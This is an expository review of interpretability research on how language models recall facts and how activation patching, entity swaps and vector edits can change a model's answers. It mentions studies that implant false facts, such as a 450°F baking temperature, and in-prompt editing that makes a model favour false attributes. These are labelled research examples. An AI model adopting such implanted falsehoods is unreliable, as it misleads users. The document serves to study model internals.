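# Transferring Internal Representations Between Entities to Change What a Language Model Believes

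## How a model recalls a fact, and what it means to move a representation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. When it processes a name such as "Paris", it computes a series of vectors (long lists of numbers), and later parts of the network use these vectors to produce facts about Paris, such as its country and language. Since about 2020, researchers have studied such vectors by moving them. For example, they take the vectors a model computed for Tokyo, put all or part of them in place of those for Paris, and ask the model questions about Paris. Sometimes they calculate a substitute vector instead of copying one. They use the answers to infer what information the vectors held. Some researchers also aim to change what a model treats as true without retraining it.

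Work of this kind divides a fact into three parts. The entity, or subject, is the person, place or thing that a prompt is about. The relation is the kind of fact requested, such as "continent of", and the attribute is the value of that relation for that entity, such as Europe.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models in these experiments are transformers, a network design that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of several dozen layers. In each layer an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP, or feed-forward layer, then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add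 their result to the vector that came in:

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

Here h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, each with its own parameters that determine which earlier tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. The model predicts the next word using only the last layer's state at the final token, so information about New Orleans has to reach that token through attention.

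In an ordinary language model, information flows only from left to right, so in "Paris is in the continent of", the states at "Paris" cannot depend on the word "continent". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text, and where the wording of the relation enters the entity's state in the first layer. A left-to-right model has to build one state for Paris that will serve any question that might follow. This makes the state worth moving, because putting Tokyo's state in the same place might redirect every question about Paris.

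### Three steps of recall

The standard account of what happens next comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). For each model they used about 1,200 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and included only prompts that the model completed correctly.

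Recall begins with enrichment, in which the early layers add information about the entity at the last token of its name, the only token in the name with access to all of it. To measure this, the researchers converted the hidden state at that token into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and calculated what share of them, leaving out common words, occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the highly ranked tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Deleting the MLP updates of ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while deleting attention updates reduced it by less than 30%, so the early MLP layers supply most of this information.

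Next, the final token receives information about the relation, before it receives the decisive information about the entity. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking the final token from attending to chosen tokens over a window of layers. Blocking the tokens outside the entity's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking the entity's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked at later layers.

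In the last step, attention heads extract the answer. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top-ranked word in an update that at least one attention layer added to the final token. The same word ranked around 1,000th on average in the entity's state, so the heads do more than pass along whatever is most prominent. Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters link the name to the attribute in 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, so some of the factual knowledge apparently sits in the heads that read the entity's state. The vocabulary ranking is only an approximate way to read a hidden state, as they note, and it is least reliable in early layers.

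### Patching

Much of the evidence about where facts sit comes from patching, which means replacing a hidden state in one run of a model with a state recorded in another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list the other names in circulation, among them interchange intervention and causal tracing. The run that supplies the state is the donor, and the run that takes it in is the receiver. If M(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, a patched run is

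M(x_receiver | h(ℓ, i) ← h_donor(ℓ, j))

To move a representation, we run the model on the receiver's prompt and replace the hidden state at layer ℓ and token i with the donor's hidden state at layer ℓ and token j. Every later layer then uses the new value in its computation at token i and at the tokens to its right.

An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the logic with a toy network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in one internal unit. For 1, 3, 5 the partial sum is 4 and the output is 9; for 4, 5, 6 the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If the hypothesis is right and researchers copy the unit's value from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. Neither run would give 14 by itself, so that result would be good evidence that the unit holds the partial sum.

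*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for isolating single attributes, does the same with cities, using "Paris is in the continent of" as the receiver and "Tokyo is a large city" as the donor. The procedure is to run the donor, save the state at the last token of "Tokyo", run the receiver, and replace the state at the last token of "Paris" with the saved one. If the patch takes effect, the answer changes from Europe to Asia. The donor sentence never mentions a continent, so the patch cannot have copied a finished answer. A second prompt, "People in Paris speak", serves as a control. With the same patch, the answer "Japanese" would indicate that the patch had moved the city as a whole, and "French" that it had moved the continent but not the language.

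Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with states from "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark, while patching it with states from an Italian translation locates information about the language of the text. A successful patch of this kind shows that the donor's state is enough to produce the new answer, but not that the model normally depends on that state. Some patches succeed through pathways the model does not ordinarily use.

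The effect of a patch depends heavily on the token and layer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) patched four newer models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that asked for capitals, languages, plurals and past tenses. In early and middle layers, a patch at the entity's token produced the donor's answer 90–100% of the time, while a patch at the final token did so about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, a patch at the final token produced the donor's answer 88–97% of the time, and a patch at the entity's token 2–4%. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the switch came around layers 20 to 22. By then the model has already moved the information it uses from the entity's token to the final token, so overwriting the entity's state has little effect. The paper also confirmed the order of the three-step account, finding that the relation began to determine the final token's state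 10 to 16 layers before the entity did.

Even a patch at the right layer can leave some of the receiver's information in place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the earliest layer after which the entity's state needs no further processing for the model to answer correctly. On average it was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then supplied this finished state only to the higher layers and used another entity's states in the layers below. Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later tokens in the prompt also draw on the entity's states from earlier layers, so one finished state often does not carry the whole fact.

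The same experiments complicate the idea of enrichment and give little support to the idea that a fact is stored in a single layer. Most facts needed processing in several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of prompts, the researchers also found a second, deeper set of layers that could replace the usual set when they disrupted it, but they could not establish whether models normally use these backup layers.

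### Four ways to make the change

Patching, as defined above, replaces the entire state at the entity's token with the donor's state. Researchers have three other options, which differ in how much of the original state they preserve.

An additive edit keeps the receiver's state h and adds a vector v to it, giving h + v. A common way to compute v is to average the states over each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Models appear to do something similar on their own, which is some reason to expect addition to work. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that when a model names a country's capital, a key part of the computation is a simple additive update, typically from the feed-forward layers.

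A subspace swap exchanges only some directions of the state. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the chosen directions, then

h_new = h_receiver − P·h_receiver + P·h_donor

The edit removes the receiver's component along those directions, inserts the donor's, and leaves the rest unchanged. If P covers every direction, the edit replaces the whole state. The hard part is finding a P that covers only the directions that encode the continent. These directions need not line up with individual neurons, so some of the methods that Huang and colleagues compare learn a rotation of the whole state and then swap the first few coordinates of the rotated state.

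All of these runtime edits last for one run of the model and act only where someone inserts them, so a second mention of Paris later in the prompt would need its own patch. A weight edit instead changes the model's parameters. It persists across runs and can affect any prompt whose processing involves those parameters, including prompts nobody checked.

### What would count as a changed belief

Whether language models have beliefs in any full sense is disputed. The experiments can proceed without settling this, because "belief" can be defined operationally as a stable tendency, across many prompts, to answer and reason as if a fact were true. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if, when asked, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it.

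Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such tendencies exist. They gave a model 16 different requests about the same case, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease. Some requests were for a probability, some for a decision about screening, and some for a bet at stated odds. They then fitted a single number per case, the supposed degree of belief, to some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining responses well, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where chance is 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower. Strong models, at least, therefore have something stable for an edit to change, though any single response is a noisy measure of it.

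A model can also support two claims about equally when asked about each directly, even though its support for one is more easily weakened. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief that Oslo is in Norway more fragile. They consider the other statements that the model does not reject, and define a belief's stability as the share of those statements under which the model's support for the belief stays above a threshold. Across 12 models, the support for a claim taken alone typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

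*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets three criteria for an implanted fact. The model should use the fact in related tasks, hold to it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents true statements. One of the paper's false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides repeating the number, a model that had absorbed this should write smart-oven code with the higher temperature and adjust its estimate of what a bakery spends on oven maintenance. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. One model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

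A single answer of "Asia" to a question about Paris is therefore weak evidence that the model's belief has changed. The patch may have changed only the answer to that wording of the question, or it may have changed too much. After a whole-state replacement, the model may also give Tokyo's language and time zone, and its answers will be consistent because they are all about Tokyo. The patch has then replaced one city with another without making the model believe that Paris, the French capital, is in Asia. An edit has to be judged on both generalization, meaning how far the change carries over to rewordings, related facts and reasoning, and specificity, meaning how far it leaves the entity's other attributes and other entities unchanged. Whole-state replacement can score very well on generalization and still fail completely on specificity.

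### Four hypotheses about storage

How well any edit can work depends on how the model stores facts. There are four main possibilities, and they imply different results for a swap.

The entity's state could be a pointer that identifies Paris and little more, and later components could use it to look up facts. The closest evidence is in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which reports individual MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond selectively to one entity, even when its name is misspelled, written as an acronym, replaced by an alias or given in another language. The heads that Geva and colleagues found, which store links from names to attributes in their own parameters, would also be consistent with a pointer.

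Alternatively, the state could be a bundle that already contains the attributes, each in its own separable directions. The "Marvel" and "armor" in Iron Man's state suggest a bundle of some kind. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) provides similar evidence from the model Pythia-2.8b, where certain attention heads extract the same attribute from an entity regardless of the prompt. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". A head that doesn't depend on the question can do this most easily if the state already contains the sport.

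The attributes might instead be entangled, sharing directions so that moving one also moves others. Huang and colleagues found both patterns in Llama 2 7B. They could separate language from continent, but none of the supervised methods they tried could separate country from language.

Finally, the model may retrieve some facts at the last token, so that the attribute never passes through the entity's state. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) point out that the state at "Mozart's" is identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is", so that state alone isn't enough to determine whether the answer is Maria or Leopold. In their analysis of Llama 2 7B, deeper layers at the relation and last tokens combine Mozart's features with the relation, drawing on further stored knowledge. Chughtai and colleagues likewise found attention heads that promote many countries whenever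 a prompt asks for a country, almost regardless of the entity.

| Hypothesis | Whole-state replacement, early layers | Subspace swap aimed at one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | All answers become the donor's | No directions hold the attribute alone; answers change together or not at all |
| Separable bundle | All answers become the donor's | The target attribute changes and the others stay |
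| Entangled bundle | All answers become the donor's | The target attribute changes and related ones change with it |
| Retrieval at the final token | Most answers change, but parts of the receiver's can survive | Little effect on facts the model fetches later |

The middle column shows that a pointer and both kinds of bundle equally predict a high success rate for whole-state replacement, such as Agarwal's 90–100%, so that result can't distinguish them. Only an edit to part of the state can, and even then a failure is ambiguous, because the right directions may exist even though the search didn't find them.

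The recall mechanism may also differ from fact to fact. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recent work as refining the three-step picture into several mechanisms whose contributions add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found such a mixture in four models, on facts whose answer depends on the year in the prompt. One route ran through the entity's last token. Another bypassed that token and carried information about the year directly to the final token, where the MLP layers turned it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes on most prompts, in proportions that varied by prompt.

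## Replacing the whole entity: subject swaps in factual questions

The coarsest edit overwrites everything a model has computed about one entity with what it has computed about another. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each, and ran matching swaps for the relation and for the answer. They compare recall to a function call in which the entity is the input, the relation is the function, and the attribute, or answer, is the return value. If the comparison holds, moving the right hidden states should change either the input or the function without changing the other.

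### Finding the states to swap

Wang and Xu drew on a collection of 26 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a product's maker. They kept only the facts that the model could complete in two wordings, such as "The capital of France is" and "Given France, its capital is". Of 253 country-capital pairs, 168 remained for Llama and 155 for Mistral. In the first wording, the model processes "France" after "capital", so its state for France may already reflect the question. Using both wordings guards against this, because "France" comes before "capital" in the second.

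To find out which states carry which information, they damaged the prompt and then repaired it one state at a time. They added random noise to the vectors of the entity's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer. Then they restored a single hidden state h from the undamaged run and measured how much of the probability returned:

score(h) = P(right answer | noise on entity, h restored) − P(right answer | noise on entity)

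Adding the noise to the relation's tokens gives a score for relation information, and adding it to both the entity's and the relation's tokens gives a score for the answer. High scores for entity information clustered at the entity's tokens in layers 0 to 14, those for relation information at the relation's tokens in layers 0 to 10, and those for the answer at the final token in layers 15 to 31. Changing the word order made little difference.

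### Four swaps

For example, the receiver might be "The capital of France is" and the donor "The currency of Japan is". Wang and Xu's four swaps differ in which of the donor's states they move into the receiver. A swap counts as successful if the first token of the model's top answer matches the first token of the answer it gives when the words of the prompt are changed instead.

| States moved from donor to receiver | Expected answer | Matches, across six relations and two wordings |
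|---|---|---|
| Entity ("Japan") | Tokyo | 92.4–97.3% |
| Relation ("currency") | Euro | 92.3–94.9% |
| Final token | Yen | 99.1–100% |
| Entity and relation together | Yen | 88.5–92.7% |

For these figures, the donor's vectors were averaged over the relevant tokens and layers of its run, and the average replaced the vectors at all of the receiver's tokens for that part. The average therefore comes from a single sentence about Japan rather than many.

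The entity swap is the most informative of the four. The vector for Japan comes from a question about currency, yet the model uses it to answer a question about capitals, so the vector cannot have carried over a finished answer. By contrast, the near-perfect result for the final token is almost guaranteed. In late layers the model is about to turn that token's state into a word, so copying the state copies the answer.

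The entity and relation swaps also don't seem to disrupt each other much, since the combined swap succeeds about as often as it would if the two failed independently. For capitals in the first wording, the separate rates of 97.1% and 93.6% multiply to 90.9%, and the combined swap matched in 91.1% of cases.

Wang and Xu don't say which of the two models these rates come from, and because of the filtering, the rates cover only facts the model already knew well. Agreement on the top answer is also a coarse test. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the underlying shift in probabilities in other models and found that only part of it carried over between questions.

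### Editing one fact in the prompt

Wang and Xu also tried to change one fact about an entity without replacing the entity. They started from a simple form of editing, stating the new fact in the prompt before asking about it, but this often fails. When a prompt says "The capital of France is Berlin" and then asks for the capital, a model usually still gives Paris a higher probability than Berlin.

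Wang and Xu explain this as a conflict between the false sentence and what the model retrieves while processing it. The state at "is" cannot depend on "Berlin", which comes later in the sentence. By the late layers, that state already holds the retrieved answer, Paris. Wang and Xu therefore overwrite the late-layer states at "is" with an average of the early-layer states at "Berlin" (layers 0 to 14). The model then processes the rest of the prompt as though it had retrieved Berlin instead of Paris.

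They tested this on 3,000 false facts, which they made by replacing the attributes in true ones. Their efficacy score is the share of cases where the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| How the prompt states the new fact | Score without patching | Score with patching |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Berlin." | 0.171 | 0.664 |
| "Given France, its capital is Berlin." | 0.143 | 0.657 |
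| As a question and its answer | 0.192 | 0.685 |

Patching roughly quadruples the score but still fails in about a third of cases. Wang and Xu acknowledge that the method needs to be more accurate, and they take the failures as a sign that the rewritten vectors don't capture all of the original knowledge. They also report the average difference between the two probabilities, but at least one of those figures is inconsistent with their definition. They give 0.231 for the unpatched question-and-answer format, but the new answer was more probable in only 19.2% of those cases, so the average could not exceed 0.192.

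Even a perfect score would show little about belief, because the test measures only whether the model ranks Berlin above Paris. Wang and Xu do not report testing France's other attributes, other countries, or conclusions that should follow from the change, such as where the French parliament meets. The edit also increases the influence of a false sentence in the prompt rather than changing the entity's own state, so its effect depends on that sentence staying in the prompt.

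### The right layer and the right token

The entity swap was applied in layers 0 to 14. The choice of layers matters because Agarwal's patches at the entity's token nearly always worked in early and middle layers and nearly always failed in late ones, while patches at the final token showed the opposite pattern. The comparison used 83 pairs of prompts in eight families: capitals, official languages, chemical symbols and five kinds of word relation, such as plurals and opposites.

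Agarwal tested every other layer and recorded when final-token patches began to transfer each kind of information more than 40% of the time at two consecutive tested layers. The last column of the table gives the layers at which final-token patches overtook entity-token patches.

| Model | Layers in model | Relation takes hold | Entity takes hold | Final-token patches overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
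| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24–26 |

The relation came first in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap is less certain. At a threshold of 50%, the gap in Llama-3.2-3B shrinks from 12 layers to 4.

A patch can also fail because it comes from too early a layer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) took hidden states from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B and moved them into a prompt that leads the model to describe the entity they represent. States from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of Wales, and those from layers 4 and 5 produced a description of the title "Princess of Wales". The model did not describe Diana until layer 6, so a patch from layer 2 would have transplanted the country instead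 of the person. This probably matters less for Agarwal's prompts, which mostly use short names and common words.

Models other than these four also show the move from the entity's position to the answer's position. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports it in three left-to-right models on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", where the answer is in the prompt. In the diffusion model studied in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, the entity's tokens mattered through about layer 24, and the blank the model had to fill took over between layers 25 and 28.

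Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, had already studied the final token's role in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of their prompts contained the answer, for instance in a short story followed by a question. In Pythia-2.8b, patching the final token before layer 13 changed nothing, and patching it after layer 27 made the model repeat the donor's answer. Patching it at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the receiver's story, so the final token at these middle layers held the request but not the answer.

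### Setting the relation against the entity

Agarwal found the same middle stage for facts the model has to recall. The receiver and donor prompts differed in both relation and entity, such as "The capital of France is" for the receiver and "The official language of Japan is" for the donor. Agarwal replaced the receiver's final-token state with the donor's. If the model still answers "Paris", the patch has had no effect. If it answers "French", it has applied the donor's relation to the receiver's entity. If it answers "Japanese", it has adopted the donor's whole answer.

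Answers like "French" dominated in middle layers and gave way to answers like "Japanese" in late layers. The switch came at layer 18 in both Llama models, 24 in Phi-2 and 32 in Qwen2.5-3B, always within two layers of where the entity took hold.

The donor and receiver must be about different entities to distinguish transferring a relation from copying an answer. In Agarwal's simpler test of relation transfer, both prompts were about France, and a patch succeeded if the model answered "French". But that was also the donor's answer, so the patch might only have copied it. Agarwal's wrong-entity control rules this out by using a donor about Japan. At the best layer in each model, 79–86% of patches produced the donor's relation applied to the receiver's entity, and at most 11% copied the donor's answer (none in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B). At that depth, the final token's state effectively specifies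 that the answer should be a language, but not which country's.

Other controls support this reading. Patches of random noise produced either kind of structured answer less than 1% of the time, and putting a prompt's own state back left at least 99% of answers unchanged. In late layers, patches from unrelated donors overwrote the answer in 92–97% of cases but almost never transferred a relation. A high success rate at the final token in late layers is weak evidence about how a model stores facts, because nearly any donor will overwrite the answer there.

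Agarwal's prompts are simple fill-in-the-blank sentences, with 12 to 33 per family, and only three of the eight families cover facts about the world. Entity and relation are also not perfectly separated. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that read the correct attribute partly from the relation's tokens, which they explained as information about the entity spreading to those tokens. This spread seems small in early layers. In "Given Japan, its currency is", the relation's tokens come after "Japan" and could have picked up information about it, yet Wang and Xu's relation swaps worked at least 93% of the time with that wording.

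### Two kinds of separability

Together, the swaps make a good case that models keep the entity and the relation apart until fairly late in the computation. If s is the state for the entity and t the state for the relation, the model computes something like

answer = f(s, t)

and an experimenter can replace s or t separately. With s from Japan and t from a question about capitals, the answer is Tokyo. This is entity–relation separability.

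Editing one belief about France requires s to have separate parts for the capital, the currency and the language, so that an experimenter can exchange one and keep the rest. This stronger condition is entity–attribute separability, and a whole-state swap cannot test it because it replaces all of s at once.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a network can store facts. In the first, the weights hold a lookup table with an entry for every combination of entity and relation, and the entity's vector is only a key to the table. In the second, the entity's vector is a sum of codes for all its attributes, and a small network uses the relation to select one of them. The paper proves that the second design can work with surprisingly short vectors, since a length of 6R log N + 1 is enough for N entities and R relations.

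The researchers trained small transformers on invented facts, and these models learned something close to the second design. When the researchers froze the selecting network and gave it suitable new entity vectors, it answered questions about a new set of facts without retraining, so in that toy setting the facts were in the vectors. But a subject swap would produce the donor's answer under either design.

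In large models, moving an entity's state into an unrelated question doesn't establish what the state contains. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took states for entities from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, put them in place of "x" in prompts such as "The largest city in x", and checked whether GPT-J produced the right attribute within 20 tokens. Accuracy ranged from 18% for a star's constellation to 92% for whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas. As they point out, the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the state contained the attribute.

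That caveat applies especially to early patches. Hochman and colleagues give the example "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the model needed to process the name up to layer 9 before it could answer "German". A donor state from layer 3 would presumably still produce the right answer, but only because the receiver's later layers would finish processing the name.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* replaced the entity's name in a question with "X" and activated a single neuron there. It tested 109 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer when the name was present. With the neuron for the right entity, the correct answer was among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron. The study tuned the strength of the activation for each entity, and its evidence from six other models was weaker. Activating one neuron adds a whole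 vector to the hidden state, and that vector could itself encode several of the entity's attributes, so the result doesn't show that the neuron is only a pointer to information stored elsewhere.

A subject swap changes which entity the question is about, without editing any individual belief about France. Replacing the whole state scores only about 40% on the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, which gives equal weight to changing one attribute and to leaving the others unchanged.

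## How much of the effect carries from one question to another

Wang and Xu's count of matching top answers doesn't measure the size of a swap's effect. Typing a new name into a question might make one answer twenty times more likely, while transferring a hidden state makes it only three times more likely, and both could produce the same top answer.

Chen and colleagues recorded how a model's hidden states change when one name replaces another in a question, then added that change to the model's hidden states on a different question. They measured how much of the effect carried over by comparing the result with the full effect of actually replacing the name in the second question.

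### Recording a change and adding it elsewhere

The paper's example replaces SLIB, a code library for the programming language Scheme, with JDeveloper, an Oracle programming tool written in Java. The receiver, or target question, is "What is the name of SLIB's developer?" The change comes from two other questions, which are about the programming language and not the developer: "What is the programming language for SLIB?" and "What programming language was used to write SLIB?"

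The researchers run each of these source questions once with SLIB and once with JDeveloper, and subtract the hidden states halfway through the model's layers. They average the two differences, giving more weight to the source whose final state is closer to the target's. They then add the average to the target's hidden states at the same depth, while its text still says SLIB, and let the remaining layers run:

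h_new = h_target(SLIB) + Σₖ wₖ · [hₖ(JDeveloper) − hₖ(SLIB)]

This additive edit acts on many tokens at once, from the start of the name to the end of the prompt. Because the questions differ in length, the main version of the method stretches or compresses the sequence of differences to fit the target. As a baseline, the researchers tried "direct reuse", which skips the target's later layers and adds the changes in the sources' output scores directly to the target's.

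### The answer contrast

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of two facts about JDeveloper. For the developer question, the answer contrast is

c = log P(Oracle Corporation) − log P(Java)

If the dataset lists several acceptable answers, P is their total probability. For the programming-language question the two terms are swapped, so a higher contrast always favours the answer to the question asked. The quantity to reproduce is d, the change in this contrast when JDeveloper actually replaces SLIB. It is measured in nats, and an increase of one nat multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by about 2.7.

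If the transferred change produces d̂ instead of d, its error is |d̂ − d|. Predicting no change gives an error of |d|. The main measure is the share of the no-change error that the transfer removes, averaged over many questions. In the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), the mean no-change error was 2.869 nats and the mean error after the transfer was 1.572 nats, so the transfer removed 45%.

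A replacement can also move two questions in the same direction. JDeveloper might make "Oracle Corporation" more likely relative to "Java" even when the question is about the programming language. Chen and colleagues therefore split the changes in the two questions, d₁ and d₂, into a relation-selective part s and a shared part h:

s = (d₁ + d₂)/2  and  h = (d₁ − d₂)/2

If d₁ = 3 for the developer question and d₂ = −1 for the language question (both numbers are invented), then s = (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and h = (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Each question has a shift of 2 nats toward Oracle and a shift of 1 nat toward its own right answer. In the developer question, the two shifts add up to 3 nats toward Oracle. In the language question, they partly cancel, leaving 1 nat toward Oracle, which counts as −1 because Java is the right answer.

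Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a transfer produces changes of 2 and −2. It is wrong by 1 nat on each question, whereas making no change would be wrong by 3 and 1, so the transfer removes half of the total error. It reproduces the shared shift exactly, but its selective part is (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so it reproduces none of the change that depends on the question.

### Results by model and format

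The experiments covered six models, two each from the Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) families. The 396 target questions came in 99 blocks, each combining two entity replacements with two relations. The researchers built the blocks in three sets of 35, 33 and 31. Each set used new entities but mostly the same relations and wordings, so the later sets test new names more than new kinds of question. The SLIB example comes from an earlier set and only illustrates the method.

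The table gives the percentage of error removed in each of the three sets, in order. A negative number means the transfer did worse than predicting no change. "Plain" means raw text without the special marker that Llama and Gemma normally place at the beginning. Qwen does not use one.

| Model | Plain: all error | Plain: selective error | With marker: all error | With marker: selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
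| Qwen 0.5B | 45, 42, 38 | 9, 17, 22 | – | – |
| Llama 1B | 49, 50, 40 | −11, 21, 0 | 57, 66, 57 | 8, 41, 18 |
| Gemma 2B | 22, 2, 18 | −10, −33, −9 | 68, 65, 58 | 36, 52, 40 |
| Qwen 7B | 51, 42, 49 | 50, 35, 37 | – | – |
| Llama 8B | 46, 49, 50 | 20, 35, 34 | 41, 51, 54 | 3, 26, 36 |
| Gemma 9B | 14, −6, 9 | −7, −22, −24 | 65, 69, 66 | 49, 57, 54 |

In plain format, the transfer removed 38–51% of the error on Qwen and Llama. Chen and colleagues also compared it with three alternatives: no change, direct reuse, and a change recorded for a different pair of entities. The transfer had to beat each one in enough blocks to pass a statistical test. It did so on every set in the two larger Qwen and Llama models. In the two small ones, it passed all three tests on the first two sets but did not reliably beat no change on the third. For Llama 1B, the average reduction on that third set was higher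 than the typical one, since the median block lost only 12% of its error.

Gemma mostly failed in plain format. Once the researchers restored the marker, it passed every test, and the transfer removed 58–69% of the error. The missing marker probably put Gemma in an abnormal state. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that without the marker, Gemma 2 models lose the extremely large values that their hidden states normally contain, and predict text less well. Gemma's failures in plain format are therefore poor evidence about how it stores facts. Restoring the marker also made the real effect of a replacement larger, so the percentages with and without it are not directly comparable.

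The researchers also put the first set of questions into each model's chat format, which adds an instruction to answer briefly. All six models passed all three tests in this format, but the share of error removed ranged from 20% in Llama 8B to 56% in Llama 1B. The same model can look like a good or a poor case for transfer depending on the question's format.

### Why the shared part dominates

The three small models did not reliably reproduce the relation-selective part in plain format. In the clearest case, Llama 1B on the first set, the transfer cut the error in the shared part from 2.72 to 1.05 nats, but the error in the selective part rose from 0.92 to 1.02. Most of the model's 49% overall score therefore came from a shift common to both questions.

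This would be puzzling if a model first worked out which attribute the question wanted and then fetched only that one. An older study of recall describes a different process. Chughtai and colleagues examined 106 short prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They traced how much each component adds directly to the score of each possible next word, and found four kinds of contribution that add up at the final token:

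- Subject heads read the entity and raise its attributes. They supplied 18% of the right answer's score.
- Relation heads raise many possible answers of the requested kind. They supplied 24%.
- Mixed heads read both and supplied 27%.
- MLP layers at the final token mostly raise many answers of the requested kind, and supplied 30%.

These shares leave out several components that lowered the right answer's score.

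Most subject heads extract their own category of attribute, such as sport or country, regardless of the question, so an entity's state can raise the scores of several attributes at once. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second, "Paris" third and "Europe" thirteenth. "France" ranked first because it is both a location of the tower, like "Paris" and "Europe", and a country, like "Belgium", so its score was raised for both reasons.

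Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed penalty of 1.5 points means only numbers with both properties score above zero. Neither circuit depends on the other. The researchers suggest that models may tend to use this approach because adding up several simple clues takes fewer steps than combining them in sequence.

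A purely additive model would have no relation-selective part at all. Suppose the score of each one-token answer were a term that depends only on the entity plus a term that depends only on the relation:

score(answer) = u(answer, entity) + v(answer, relation)

Replacing SLIB with JDeveloper would change only u. The shift toward Oracle over Java would be the same size in both questions, so d₂ = −d₁ and s = 0. A selective part can arise only if something in the model responds to the combination of entity and relation.

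The models that Chen and colleagues tested are not purely additive, but most of the effect is shared across questions. On the first set in plain format, the selective part accounted for 9–38% of the variation in the real effect, with the lowest share in Llama 1B. A transfer can therefore score well overall while missing most of what is specific to each question.

Chughtai and colleagues found some components that combine the two kinds of information. One subject head attended more to the entity when the prompt asked for a country or city, although they saw only a handful of such cases. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often favoured the right answer for the entity. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models use more sophisticated circuits. The better selective scores of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B are consistent with that interpretation.

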